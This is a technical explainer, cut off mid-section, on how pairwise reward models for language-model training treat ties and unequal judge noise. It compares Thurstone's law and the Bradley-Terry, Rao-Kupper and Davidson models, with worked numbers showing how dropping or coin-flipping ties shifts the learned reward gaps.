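# Ties, indifference and unequal variance in reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

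## What does a pairwise reward model assume about the person who compares?

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, learned from human or machine judgments. Companies that build language models use these scores to train for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or an apology sounds sincere. Usually, somebody reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. To turn these judgments into scores, developers need a statistical model of the person who makes them, and they usually choose the Bradley-Terry model. It does not allow the verdict "about the same", and it assumes the same amount of noise for every response. Psychologists and statisticians developed alternatives to both simplifications decades before anyone trained a language model.

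### From pairs to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of responses, ask people to pick the better of each pair, and train a reward model on the picks. In the last step, the instruction-following model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

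The reward model is usually a language model, often a copy of the instruction-following model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. This number is used in place of the judges' assessments for many responses that no judge has read, so any errors in the statistical model's assumptions about the judges also affect the scores for those responses.

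The recipe for the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers and verifiers for logic, code and science, and a pairwise reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta trained Bradley-Terry reward models to guide the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026).

### Thurstone's law

A pairwise reward model assumes that a judge comparing two responses perceives some value in each and picks the one with the higher value. Economists and psychologists call this value a latent utility because researchers observe only the pick. It consists of a mean that is fixed for each response and a random error that changes from one judge or occasion to the next.

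In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how people compare things such as handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights. The same observer, comparing the same two specimens twice, may choose differently, so he reasoned that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He called the standard deviation of those fluctuations the specimen's discriminal dispersion (here, its dispersion). An ambiguous specimen, which looks excellent on one occasion and mediocre on another, has a large dispersion.

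Write m1 and m2 for the mean utilities of A and B, σ1 and σ2 for their dispersions, and r for the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are jointly normal, the difference between the two utilities is normal as well, with mean m1 − m2 and standard deviation √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2). A wins whenever the difference comes out above zero. The share of votes for A therefore fixes how many standard deviations the mean difference lies above zero. That number is z, the normal deviate of the observed proportion: 0 for a 50 per cent vote, 1 for 84 per cent, 2 for about 98 per cent. Thurstone's general law follows:

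m1 − m2 = z · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

The difference in means implied by a vote depends on the dispersions of the two responses and the correlation between their errors. Suppose 84 per cent of votes go to A, so that z is 1. If both dispersions are 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the difference in means is 1.41. If people find B hard to place and its dispersion is 3, the same vote implies a difference of 3.16. If both dispersions are 1 but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a judge in a generous mood marks both responses up, the difference is 1.00.

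Thurstone distinguished five cases, each of which buys simplicity with further assumptions.

| Case | Dispersions | Correlation of errors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | May differ from item to item | In practice, one constant value for all pairs | One, judging each pair many times |
| II | May differ from item to item | As in Case I | Many, each judging each pair once |
| III | May differ from item to item | Zero | One or many |
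| IV | Differ only slightly | Zero | One or many |
| V | All equal | Zero | One or many |

Case IV is meant to simplify calculation by hand. When σ1 and σ2 are close, the square root is approximately 0.707 · (σ1 + σ2), which makes the equations linear. Case V assumes equal dispersions and uses their common value as the unit of measurement. The law then becomes m1 − m2 = 1.41 · z, so the vote share alone determines the difference.

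Thurstone thought Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, was good enough for "rather coarse scaling", but wrote that nobody should make that assumption "without experimental test". Pairwise votes may not be enough to test it, because a noisier response and a smaller difference in means can produce the same percentage.

Thurstone did not regard the normal distribution as an assumption for a single observer (Case I), because he defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations normal. It becomes an assumption for a group (Case II), and he considered it safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimen. Reward models pool the votes of many judges, and on some prompts the judges are split in that way.

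Thurstone's law also counts every positive difference, however small, as a preference for A, which he called probably not quite correct. He treated the error as minor and restricted the law to forced-choice experiments, which do not allow "equal" as an answer. Judges with an indifference threshold, the smallest perceived difference they consider worth reporting, would sometimes prefer to say "tie", and the later models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson assign that answer a probability.

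### Bradley-Terry as the logistic relative of Case V

The Bradley-Terry model is younger than Thurstone's law by a year or by a quarter of a century, depending on who gets the credit. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and d = R(A) − R(B) for the reward gap. The model's formula is

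P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ(d). (The σ with a bracket after it has nothing to do with dispersions.)

The formula follows from Thurstone's model if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). Each response's latent utility is its score plus its error, so B's utility falls below a level u with probability exp(−exp(R(B) − u)). Multiplying this by the probability density of A's utility at u and integrating over all u gives the probability that A's utility is higher than B's, which is exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

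The standard reward model keeps every structural assumption of Thurstone's Case V, in which errors are independent and have one fixed scale for all responses. Its Gumbel errors have scale 1 and therefore a standard deviation of about 1.28. In effect, the model assigns the same dispersion of about 1.28 reward units to every response to every prompt, whether the response is a line of arithmetic or a poem about the judge's home town.

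The change from normal to Gumbel errors matters little by comparison. If the gap is divided by 1.7 before the normal curve is applied, the two models' predicted vote shares never differ by more than one percentage point. At a gap of 1, A gets 73 per cent of the votes under the logistic formula and 72 per cent under the normal one. Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar in practice. In the far tails, however, the predictions can differ by a large factor. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins about one comparison in 400 under the logistic formula and about one in 4,800 under the normal one, so a stray vote against an obvious favourite affects a normal model more.

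Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why a judge's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. It assumes that a judge's reaction to an item builds up from many small impressions. If the reaction is their average, it tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the reaction is the strongest single impression, it tends for most common distributions towards a Gumbel, which gives Bradley-Terry. The argument is appealing, but probably nobody chose the reward model's loss function because of it.

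Other assumptions lead to the same formula. Suppose perceived quality follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Better responses then have larger dispersions, unlike in Case V, but the win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. This model is still compatible with equal dispersions, because taking logarithms makes all the dispersions equal without changing the order of any two values. The formula can also be derived without any latent utility, from axioms about how odds should combine. A good fit to the votes is therefore weak evidence about how the judge reaches a decision. The equal-dispersion assumption applies specifically to the scale of the reward, which is also the scale on which developers then train the policy.

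### What the loss does with votes

To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdicts that people actually returned. For one pair this loss is

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response already leads by 2, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by 2. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, so surprising votes move the scores most. People first used this loss to train simple scoring networks. *Step 3.5 Flash* still uses a loss of this form on pairs to train a reward model that reasons in text before it gives a verdict.

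Now let several judges vote on the same pair, and let a share q of them prefer A. Developers can use that share as the training target in place of a single winner, in which case it is a soft label. The loss becomes −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d), and it reaches its minimum where σ(d) = q, that is, at

d = log(q / (1 − q))

A 60 per cent vote gives a reward gap of 0.41, 75 per cent gives 1.10 and 90 per cent gives 2.20. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. A unanimous vote has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With only one vote per pair, every vote is unanimous, and the gaps stay finite only because training stops early and the network has to score similar responses alike. Lambert notes that reward models are most commonly trained for a single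 pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

The votes don't determine the zero point or the unit of the scores. Adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt changes no gap, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model in which the errors have a different scale s for each prompt, so a score gap of d gives a win probability of σ(d/s). Doubling both d and s leaves every vote share unchanged. The standard model sets s to 1 everywhere, so if judges are noisier than usual on a prompt, the extra noise appears as a smaller gap.

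### What the policy does with scores

A policy that simply chased the highest score would soon find responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting model. The charge is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are the same:

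maximise: average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, while a small one lets it go after reward. The problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective. It turns into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second costs nothing only when the policy equals π*.

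For two responses to the same prompt, the solution multiplies their starting odds by exp(d/β). Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and 60 per cent of judges prefer A, so that d is 0.41. At β = 1, the policy writes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, which matches the judges' split. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A 98 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but a low β still makes the policy write the response preferred by a modest majority almost every time.

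Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, rearranges the same solution to give the reward as R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Z term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so d can be computed from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to those responses. DPO puts this expression for d into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

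DPO makes the same assumptions about the judge as a pairwise reward model, and its β includes one of them, the judge's noise level. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that when the judges' noise has scale s, the β in the DPO loss equals the KL coefficient divided by s. Tuning β therefore sets both how far the policy may move from the reference policy and how noisy the judges are assumed to be.

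### One gap for three kinds of even vote

If a hundred people compare two responses and fifty choose each, the formula d = log(q / (1 − q)) gives a reward gap of zero.

When judges split evenly between two responses, giving them equal scores is sensible if the responses really are equally good, say two phrasings of the same correct explanation. Each judge sees almost no difference, so errors in judgment decide the vote. But equal scores can hide a difference in how easy the responses are to judge. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined two handwriting specimens of the same mean excellence, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous. Judges split evenly between them. Against a weaker third specimen, the clear one wins perhaps 90 or 95 per cent of the time and the ambiguous one only 70 or 80. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce this pattern, because two responses with equal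 scores must have the same chance of beating any third.

Careless judges can also produce a fifty-fifty result when one response is plainly better, because people who click at random split evenly on any pair. If half the judges click at random, a response that attentive judges would prefer 90 per cent of the time gets 70 per cent of the votes, and its fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. The model has no term for inattention, so the fitted rewards make the responses look closer in quality than attentive judges would find them.

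Votes also split fifty-fifty when judges have strong but opposing preferences. Suppose half the judges want a blunt answer to a question about a failing marriage, the other half want a gentle one, and each judge perceives a gap of 4 in favour of their preferred answer. Each judge then chooses that answer 98 per cent of the time, so none of them is indifferent or careless. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up for such data, in which each judge has personal utilities with Gumbel noise added and developers fit a single reward to the pooled votes. The pooled share for this pair is 50 per cent, so the fitted gap is zero, as it would be if each judge perceived a gap of 10. Responses that split judges because they value them differently are contested outputs, and Thurstone's proviso about split groups excluded this case.

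When the gap d is zero, exp(d/β) equals 1 for every β, so the policy produces the two responses in the same proportions as its starting model. This is harmless if the responses are interchangeable phrasings. If the judges were careless, the policy misses an improvement that attentive judges would have identified. If the public is divided, the starting model's proportions determine how often each side gets the answer it dislikes. DPO does not avoid this problem because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and has no theory of whose preferences count.

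## How do the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give a tie a probability?

Judges often declare ties when they are allowed to, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not give a tie a probability. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, reports that analysts at the time ignored ties, split them equally between the two items, or assigned them at random.

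Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) made the tie a third outcome with its own probability. Both models add one parameter, ν, to Bradley-Terry and reduce to it when ν takes its lowest value. They explain a judge's ties differently, so they also differ in how much one tie should move the scores.

### A threshold on the perceived difference

As Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges have no real preference because their perception "is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. They therefore added an indifference threshold, α, to their model. The judge votes for A if A seems better by more than α, for B if B seems better by more than α, and otherwise declares a tie.

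To get probabilities from this rule, we need the distribution of the perceived difference. The difference between Bradley-Terry's two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. The perceived difference is thus the reward gap d plus a logistic error. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, writes A's chance of winning as an area under the logistic curve, which amounts to the chance that the perceived difference exceeds zero. Rao and Kupper moved the boundary from zero to α:

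P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Suppose α is 1.1 and A leads by 2. The judge votes for A unless the error falls below −0.9, so A wins 71 per cent of the verdicts. The judge votes for B only if the error falls below −3.1, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The remaining 25 per cent of verdicts are ties.

The model is easier to compare with others after substituting ν = exp(α). A's probability becomes exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + ν exp(R(B))), as if B's strength had grown by a factor of ν, and the tie probability simplifies to

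P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and ties have zero probability. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so when ν is 3, judges call half of such pairs a tie.

Glenn and David had published the same idea in 1960, using Thurstone's normal curve. In an early version of their model, in the 1959 thesis, the judge declares a tie whenever the difference lies between −t and t, and t is estimated together with the mean utilities by least squares. Switching from normal to logistic errors makes as little difference here as it did without ties. If we choose t so that evenly matched pairs tie half the time, and divide the gap by 1.7 as before, the normal model predicts 69 per cent wins, 28 per cent ties and 3 per cent losses at a gap of 2.

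Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, treats these threshold models as one family. In each model, the judge divides the range of perceived differences into segments, one for each permitted answer. With logistic errors, two segments give Bradley-Terry and three give Rao-Kupper. With normal errors, three segments give Glenn and David's model. More segments allow for answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

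The three original papers on ties all used data from the same experiment, in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They could give seven answers, from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. When Agresti fitted the logistic version, the "no preference" segment ran from −0.37 to 0.37. The best and worst ribbons were 1.94 apart on the same scale. The fitted model predicted that 2.5 of the 30 secretaries would have no preference between those two ribbons, and three actually had none.

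### A tie as a third option

Davidson started from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which says that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If customers choose tea over coffee two to one, they should still do so after the café adds juice to the menu, because juice takes customers from both in proportion. Davidson treated a tie as an added option, like the juice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a win for A against a win for B are exp(d), and he required them to remain exp(d) when judges can also declare a tie.

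That requirement leaves open how often they do. Davidson added a second one, that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The formulas follow in a few lines. To have odds of exp(d), the win probabilities must be k · exp(d/2) for A and k · exp(−d/2) for B, for some number k. Their geometric mean is k, so the tie probability is a constant times k. Call the constant 2ν. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, k must be 1/S, where

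S = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν

and so

P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / S

P(B wins) = exp(−d/2) / S

P(tie) = 2ν / S

The 2 in front of ν is a convention that not all papers follow. Chen and colleagues include it. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write the whole constant as δ, and Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write it as ν. Including the 2 makes ν easy to interpret, because ν is the odds that two equally good responses tie. At ν = 1 they tie half the time. A developer who copied ν = 1 into code that omits the 2 would get ties on only a third of such pairs.

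Firth and colleagues note two practical reasons for choosing the geometric mean. It has the same units as the strengths, so the tie parameter has no units, and it makes ties most likely between items of equal strength. But Davidson's second requirement stipulates how a tie probability should behave, and nobody derived it from observing judges, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold describes something a judge might be doing.

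Davidson's formula can be derived from a latent-utility model. Suppose the judge chooses among three options, "A", "B" and "tie", each with its own independent Gumbel error. If the mean utility of "tie" is the average of the two scores plus log(2ν), the choice probabilities are exactly Davidson's. The judge in this model treats "tie" as a separate answer, with an error unrelated to the impressions of A and B. This is a little strange as a description of somebody reading two responses, since one would expect ties to come from those impressions.

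Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model also splits into two stages. In the first, the judge reaches a decision with odds cosh(d/2)/ν, where cosh(d/2) is the average of exp(d/2) and exp(−d/2). In the second, if the judge has reached a decision, the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives each response's probability of winning. Rao and Kupper's model does not split this way, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and which response it is.

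Davidson's model also extends naturally, through the Luce axiom, to judges who compare more than two responses at once. Firth and colleagues make the weight of any tie for first place proportional to the geometric mean of the tied responses' strengths, with a separate constant for two-way ties, three-way ties and so on. When a judge names a single winner, the odds that it is one response rather than another are still those of Bradley-Terry.

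Some judges favour whichever response they read first. Davidson and Beaver accounted for this in 1977 by multiplying the strength of the first response by a constant. Arnaudo and colleagues point out that ties then become most likely when the first response is worse by the size of the bias, instead of when the two are equally good. The threshold model has the same property if the bias is added to the gap. This is arguably correct for that model, since a biased judge perceives no difference when the first response is worse by that amount.

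### The same gaps under both models

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, so they set ν to 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and to 1 in Davidson's. With those values, the formulas give the following percentages.

| Reward gap | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rao-Kupper | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 0 | Davidson | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 71.1 | 24.6 | 4.3 |
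| 2 | Davidson | 53.4 | 39.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | Rao-Kupper | 94.8 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Davidson | 77.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |

We chose the two values of ν so that both models give evenly matched pairs the same tie probability. As the gap d widens, that probability shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−d) in the Rao-Kupper model and to exp(−d/2) in Davidson's. Davidson's shrinks more slowly because, in the three-option story, "tie" is only half as far behind the better response as the worse response is. At a gap of 8, the tie probability is about 1 in 1,100 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in 28 in Davidson's.

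Data on a single pair cannot show which model is right. Wins, ties and losses on one pair give two independent proportions, and each model has two adjustable parameters, d and ν, so both fit perfectly. Telling the models apart requires pairs with different gaps and the same ν.

The ribbon experiment is a weak test of this kind. Besides threshold models, Agresti fitted a step model, in which the odds between adjacent answers, such as "no preference" and "mild preference", depend on the difference in merit. With three answers, the step model is Davidson's. On the seven-answer data, the misfit statistic was 48.2 for the step model and 49.8 for the logistic threshold model, each with 53 degrees of freedom. Both fit well, and the difference of 1.6 is too small to favor either. There were only 300 judgments, and no two ribbons were far enough apart for the models' tails to matter much. The same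 30 people also judged every pair, so the judgments may not be independent, which Agresti says would invalidate the standard errors.

### What permission to tie does to the winners

The two models predict different odds between the responses among judges who state a preference. In a forced choice with a gap of 2, the better response gets 88.1 per cent of the votes and the worse one gets 11.9 per cent. If ties are allowed, each response loses 39 per cent of its votes under Davidson's model with ν = 1, and the odds between them remain 7.4 to 1. Under the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, the better response loses 19 per cent of its votes and the worse one loses 64 per cent, so the odds rise to 16.5 to 1.

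The threshold removes so many upsets because most of them are narrow. A judge prefers the worse response only when the error exceeds a gap of 2, and the error seldom exceeds it by much. Most judges who would have picked the worse response in a forced choice therefore perceive a difference too small to report. Many judges who vote for the better response perceive a large difference, so the threshold doesn't change their votes.

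An experiment could compare the two models by showing the same pairs to two groups of similar judges and letting only one group declare ties. Under Davidson's model, the better response's share of clear verdicts in that group should equal its share of forced choices in the other, 88.1 per cent in the example. Under Rao and Kupper's model, its share of clear verdicts should be higher, at 94.3 per cent. This matters when combining a dataset that allowed ties with one that did not, because under Rao and Kupper's model the same pair of responses would produce different shares of clear verdicts in the two datasets.

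### How far a tie moves the scores

Developers can fit both models in the same way as Bradley-Terry. Arnaudo and colleagues note that the log-likelihood is concave in both cases, so an analyst who estimates the scores directly need not worry about getting stuck in a local optimum. (A neural network that computes the scores offers no such guarantee for its weights.)

Each training step changes the gap in proportion to the slope of the log-probability with respect to d. A positive slope increases A's lead over B and a negative slope reduces it. In Rao and Kupper's model the slopes are:

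- for a win by A, 1 − P(A wins)
- for a win by B, −(1 − P(B wins))
- for a tie, P(B wins) − P(A wins)

The slope for a tie is the sum of the slopes for a win for A and a win for B. This is because taking the logarithm turns the product formula for the tie probability into a sum, and the factor ν² − 1 does not depend on d. One tie therefore changes the gap as much as a win for A and a win for B together on the same pair.

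Davidson's tie probability is a constant times the square root of the product, and the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm. A tie is then worth half a win for A plus half a win for B:

- for a win by A, P(B wins) + ½ P(tie)
- for a win by B, −(P(A wins) + ½ P(tie))
- for a tie, ½ (P(B wins) − P(A wins))

In both models, a tie pushes the gap towards zero and has no effect if the gap is already zero. The push is stronger in Rao and Kupper's model. With the values of ν from the table, the slope for a tie when A leads by 2 is −0.67 in Rao and Kupper's model and −0.23 in Davidson's. When A leads by 4, the slopes are −0.94 and −0.38. The correction is larger in Rao and Kupper's model because a tie at that gap is less likely, with a probability of one in twenty compared with one in five in Davidson's.

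Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives a chess example that shows what this does to the estimates. One player beats another 32 times, loses 8 times and draws 32 times. If a draw counts as half a win, the score is 48 to 24. The table gives the gap that each method infers from these results when it has no other games to go on. (The figures for Davidson's model and for half wins follow Edwards; the rest are calculations for illustration.)

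| Method | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, each tie counted as half a win for each side | 0.69 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.93 |
| Davidson | 1.39 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties dropped | 1.39 |

Suppose the first player wins 32 games, draws 32 and loses 8. In the Rao-Kupper model, the estimated difference between the players' log-strengths is the average of the log-odds that the first player wins (32 to 40) and the log-odds that the first player at least draws (64 to 8), so it depends on the number of draws. In the Davidson model, the estimate is the logarithm of 32/8, which ignores the draws.

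The statistician H. A. David, who co-developed the normal threshold model, objected to that, and Edwards agrees. In Edwards's example, a score of 15 wins to 4 suggests a considerable difference in strength, but a smaller one if many draws came before each win, since most of the time neither player could beat the other. Edwards recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating the tendency to draw. The result is consistent with Glickman's simple method of counting each draw as half a win.

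David's objection is weaker for reward models than it seems, because it holds only if ν can vary freely from pair to pair. A developer would normally use one ν for a whole dataset, and then ties do affect the estimated gap. With ν held at 1, 32 wins and 8 losses imply a gap of 2.77 if there are no ties, 1.39 if there are 32, and 0.27 if there are 320.

### Ties as half wins

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots and vote. According to Ameli and colleagues, it ranked the chatbots by counting half of each pair's ties as wins for one chatbot and half as wins for the other, then fitting a model without ties. Reward-model developers do the same when they give a tied pair a soft label of 0.5. Chess has awarded half a point for a draw for much longer.

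Davidson's model gives some justification for counting a tie as half a win. If a win earns one point, a tie half a point and a loss nothing, the slope for any verdict is the points that A received minus the points that the model expected A to receive. Firth and colleagues show that an analyst can therefore fit the scores using only each item's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties. If every item meets every other equally often, the fitted strengths rank the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. Rao and Kupper's model does not reduce the data to points in this way.

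When ν = 1, the denominator S is a perfect square, and the probabilities are σ(d/2)² for a win by A, σ(−d/2)² for a win by B and 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) for a tie. The same probabilities would result if each judge cast two independent Bradley-Terry votes on a pair with half the gap, and declared a tie whenever the votes disagreed. The expected number of points for A is then σ(d/2), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap halved.

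That makes the half-win method equivalent to Davidson's model with ν = 1, except that every estimated gap is half as large. In Edwards's example, the half-win method estimates a gap of 0.69 and Davidson's model estimates 1.39. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) finds the same relationship in the Elo system for rating chess players. Elo's half point for a draw implies Davidson's model with a fixed frequency of draws, up to a change of scale, and the paper proposes fitting that frequency to the data.

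The factor of two doesn't change the ranking, but it matters for a reward model because the ideal policy depends on d/β, so halving every gap d has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty β. When judges declare ties on noticeably more or fewer than half of evenly matched pairs, ν is not 1 and no single rescaling turns one set of scores into the other.

### Clear wins and a fixed margin

Suppose a developer adopts Rao and Kupper's model but trains only on pairs with a clear winner. The loss for each pair is then

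loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − α)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a fixed margin. The chosen response must lead by α before the loss falls to 0.69, the value of the standard loss when the scores are equal. Chen and colleagues point out that ODPO, a variant of DPO that subtracts an offset from the gap, has the same loss as their Rao-Kupper version of DPO on clear preferences when the offset is constant. So a developer who added such a margin only to separate good responses from bad ones has, perhaps unintentionally, used the win probability of a judge with an indifference threshold.

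The margin loss matches the Rao-Kupper model only on wins, however. In the full model, a large threshold makes wins harder to obtain but also makes ties common, which limits the estimated gaps. A margin loss on clear wins also makes wins harder to obtain, but it has no ties to limit the gaps. Fitting the full Rao-Kupper model to Edwards's 32 wins, 32 ties and 8 losses gives a threshold of 1.15 and a gap of 0.93. If we keep that threshold as the margin but delete the ties, the gap that minimises the loss is 2.29.

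The error comes from using the probability that A wins, when the data contain only pairs on which somebody won. The loss should use the probability that A wins given that the verdict is not a tie:

P(A wins) / (P(A wins) + P(B wins))

With the same threshold of 1.15, this corrected loss recovers the gap of 0.93, even though the ties are missing. But the developer has to know the threshold in advance, because a small gap with a large threshold fits the 32 wins and 8 losses just as well as a larger gap with a small threshold. Under Davidson's model, the corrected probability is σ(d) for every ν, so the right loss for clear wins is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with no margin.

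## What happens to the learned rewards when ties are dropped, forced or modelled?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found no substantial preference dataset in which judges had marked ties. Annotation guidelines usually told judges to name a winner on every pair, and developers often removed close pairs afterwards. Meta's developers trained Llama 3 with DPO on pairs in which one response was labelled "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses, according to the Llama 3 report, which Chen and colleagues quote. For Qwen2, Alibaba's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the two that a reward model ranked highest and lowest, so close pairs seldom entered the data.

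Other developers keep near-equal pairs and handle them in the loss, either by counting each tie as half a win for each side or by fitting the Rao-Kupper model. If judges also stated how strongly they preferred the winner, developers may require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences. Each of these choices changes the learned reward gaps, even if the judges' opinions stay the same.

### One pair, three learned gaps

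Suppose the Rao-Kupper model describes the judges perfectly, with ν = 5, so that they call two thirds of equally good pairs a tie. If the true reward gap is 1 in favour of A, then A wins 35.2 per cent of the verdicts, B wins 6.9 per cent and 57.9 per cent are ties. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model with the right ν to these verdicts recovers the gap of 1.

If the developer forbids ties, and judges who would have declared one toss a coin instead, A's share of the votes rises to 35.2 + 29.0 = 64.2 per cent, which gives a Bradley-Terry reward gap of log(64.2/35.8) = 0.58. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same gap, because a soft label of 0.5 has the same average effect on the loss as a fair coin toss.

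If the developer allows ties and then deletes them, A wins 35.2 of the remaining 42.1 points, or 84 per cent. Bradley-Terry then learns a reward gap of 1.64, nearly three times the gap it learns when ties are settled by coin flips.

Breaking ties by coin flip shrinks the reward gap between A and B because it adds the same number of votes to both sides, which pulls the result towards an even split. Dropping ties inflates the gap because it removes a larger share of B's wins. The indifference threshold turns about half of A's forced-choice wins into ties, compared with three quarters of B's.

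The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, still with ν = 5.

| True gap | Learned gap, ties settled by coin | Learned gap, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 5.53 |

Breaking ties by coin flip multiplies a small reward gap by 1 − T², and dropping ties multiplies it by 1 + T, where T is the share of equally good pairs that judges call a tie. If T is two thirds, the factors are 0.56 and 1.67. For large gaps the error stops growing, and dropping ties never adds more than log ν, which is 1.61 here. A stricter filter that also removes weak preferences acts like a larger ν, but the inflated gap always stays below twice the true one.

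Under Davidson's model, dropping ties leaves the gap unbiased but wastes data. With Davidson's ν set to 2, equally good pairs again tie two thirds of the time. At a gap of 1, the developer keeps 36 of every 100 verdicts paid for, but loses only about 15 per cent of the statistical information about the gap, because ties between nearly equal responses provide little information about which is better. The loss rises to 44 per cent at a gap of 2 and 82 per cent at a gap of 4, where a tie is strong evidence against an even larger gap. Breaking ties by coin flip shrinks the gap of 1 to 0.34, a larger distortion than under Rao and Kupper's model.

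The figure of 0.58 depends heavily on the assumption that judges flip a coin when their impression falls short of the threshold. Such judges may still lean one way. If they follow that lean when they have to choose, A wins 73 per cent of the votes and Bradley-Terry recovers the true gap of 1, so forcing a choice does no harm. Developers could check by asking everyone who declares a tie which response they would pick if they had to. In the example, these judges would pick A 65 per cent of the time if they followed a faint preference, and 50 per cent of the time if they had none. Real judges are probably somewhere in between.

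### A correction for forced ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the shrinkage for any gap. They assume that the Rao-Kupper model is true and that judges settle ties at random. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry then learns

learned gap = d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)·exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν·exp(−d)) ]

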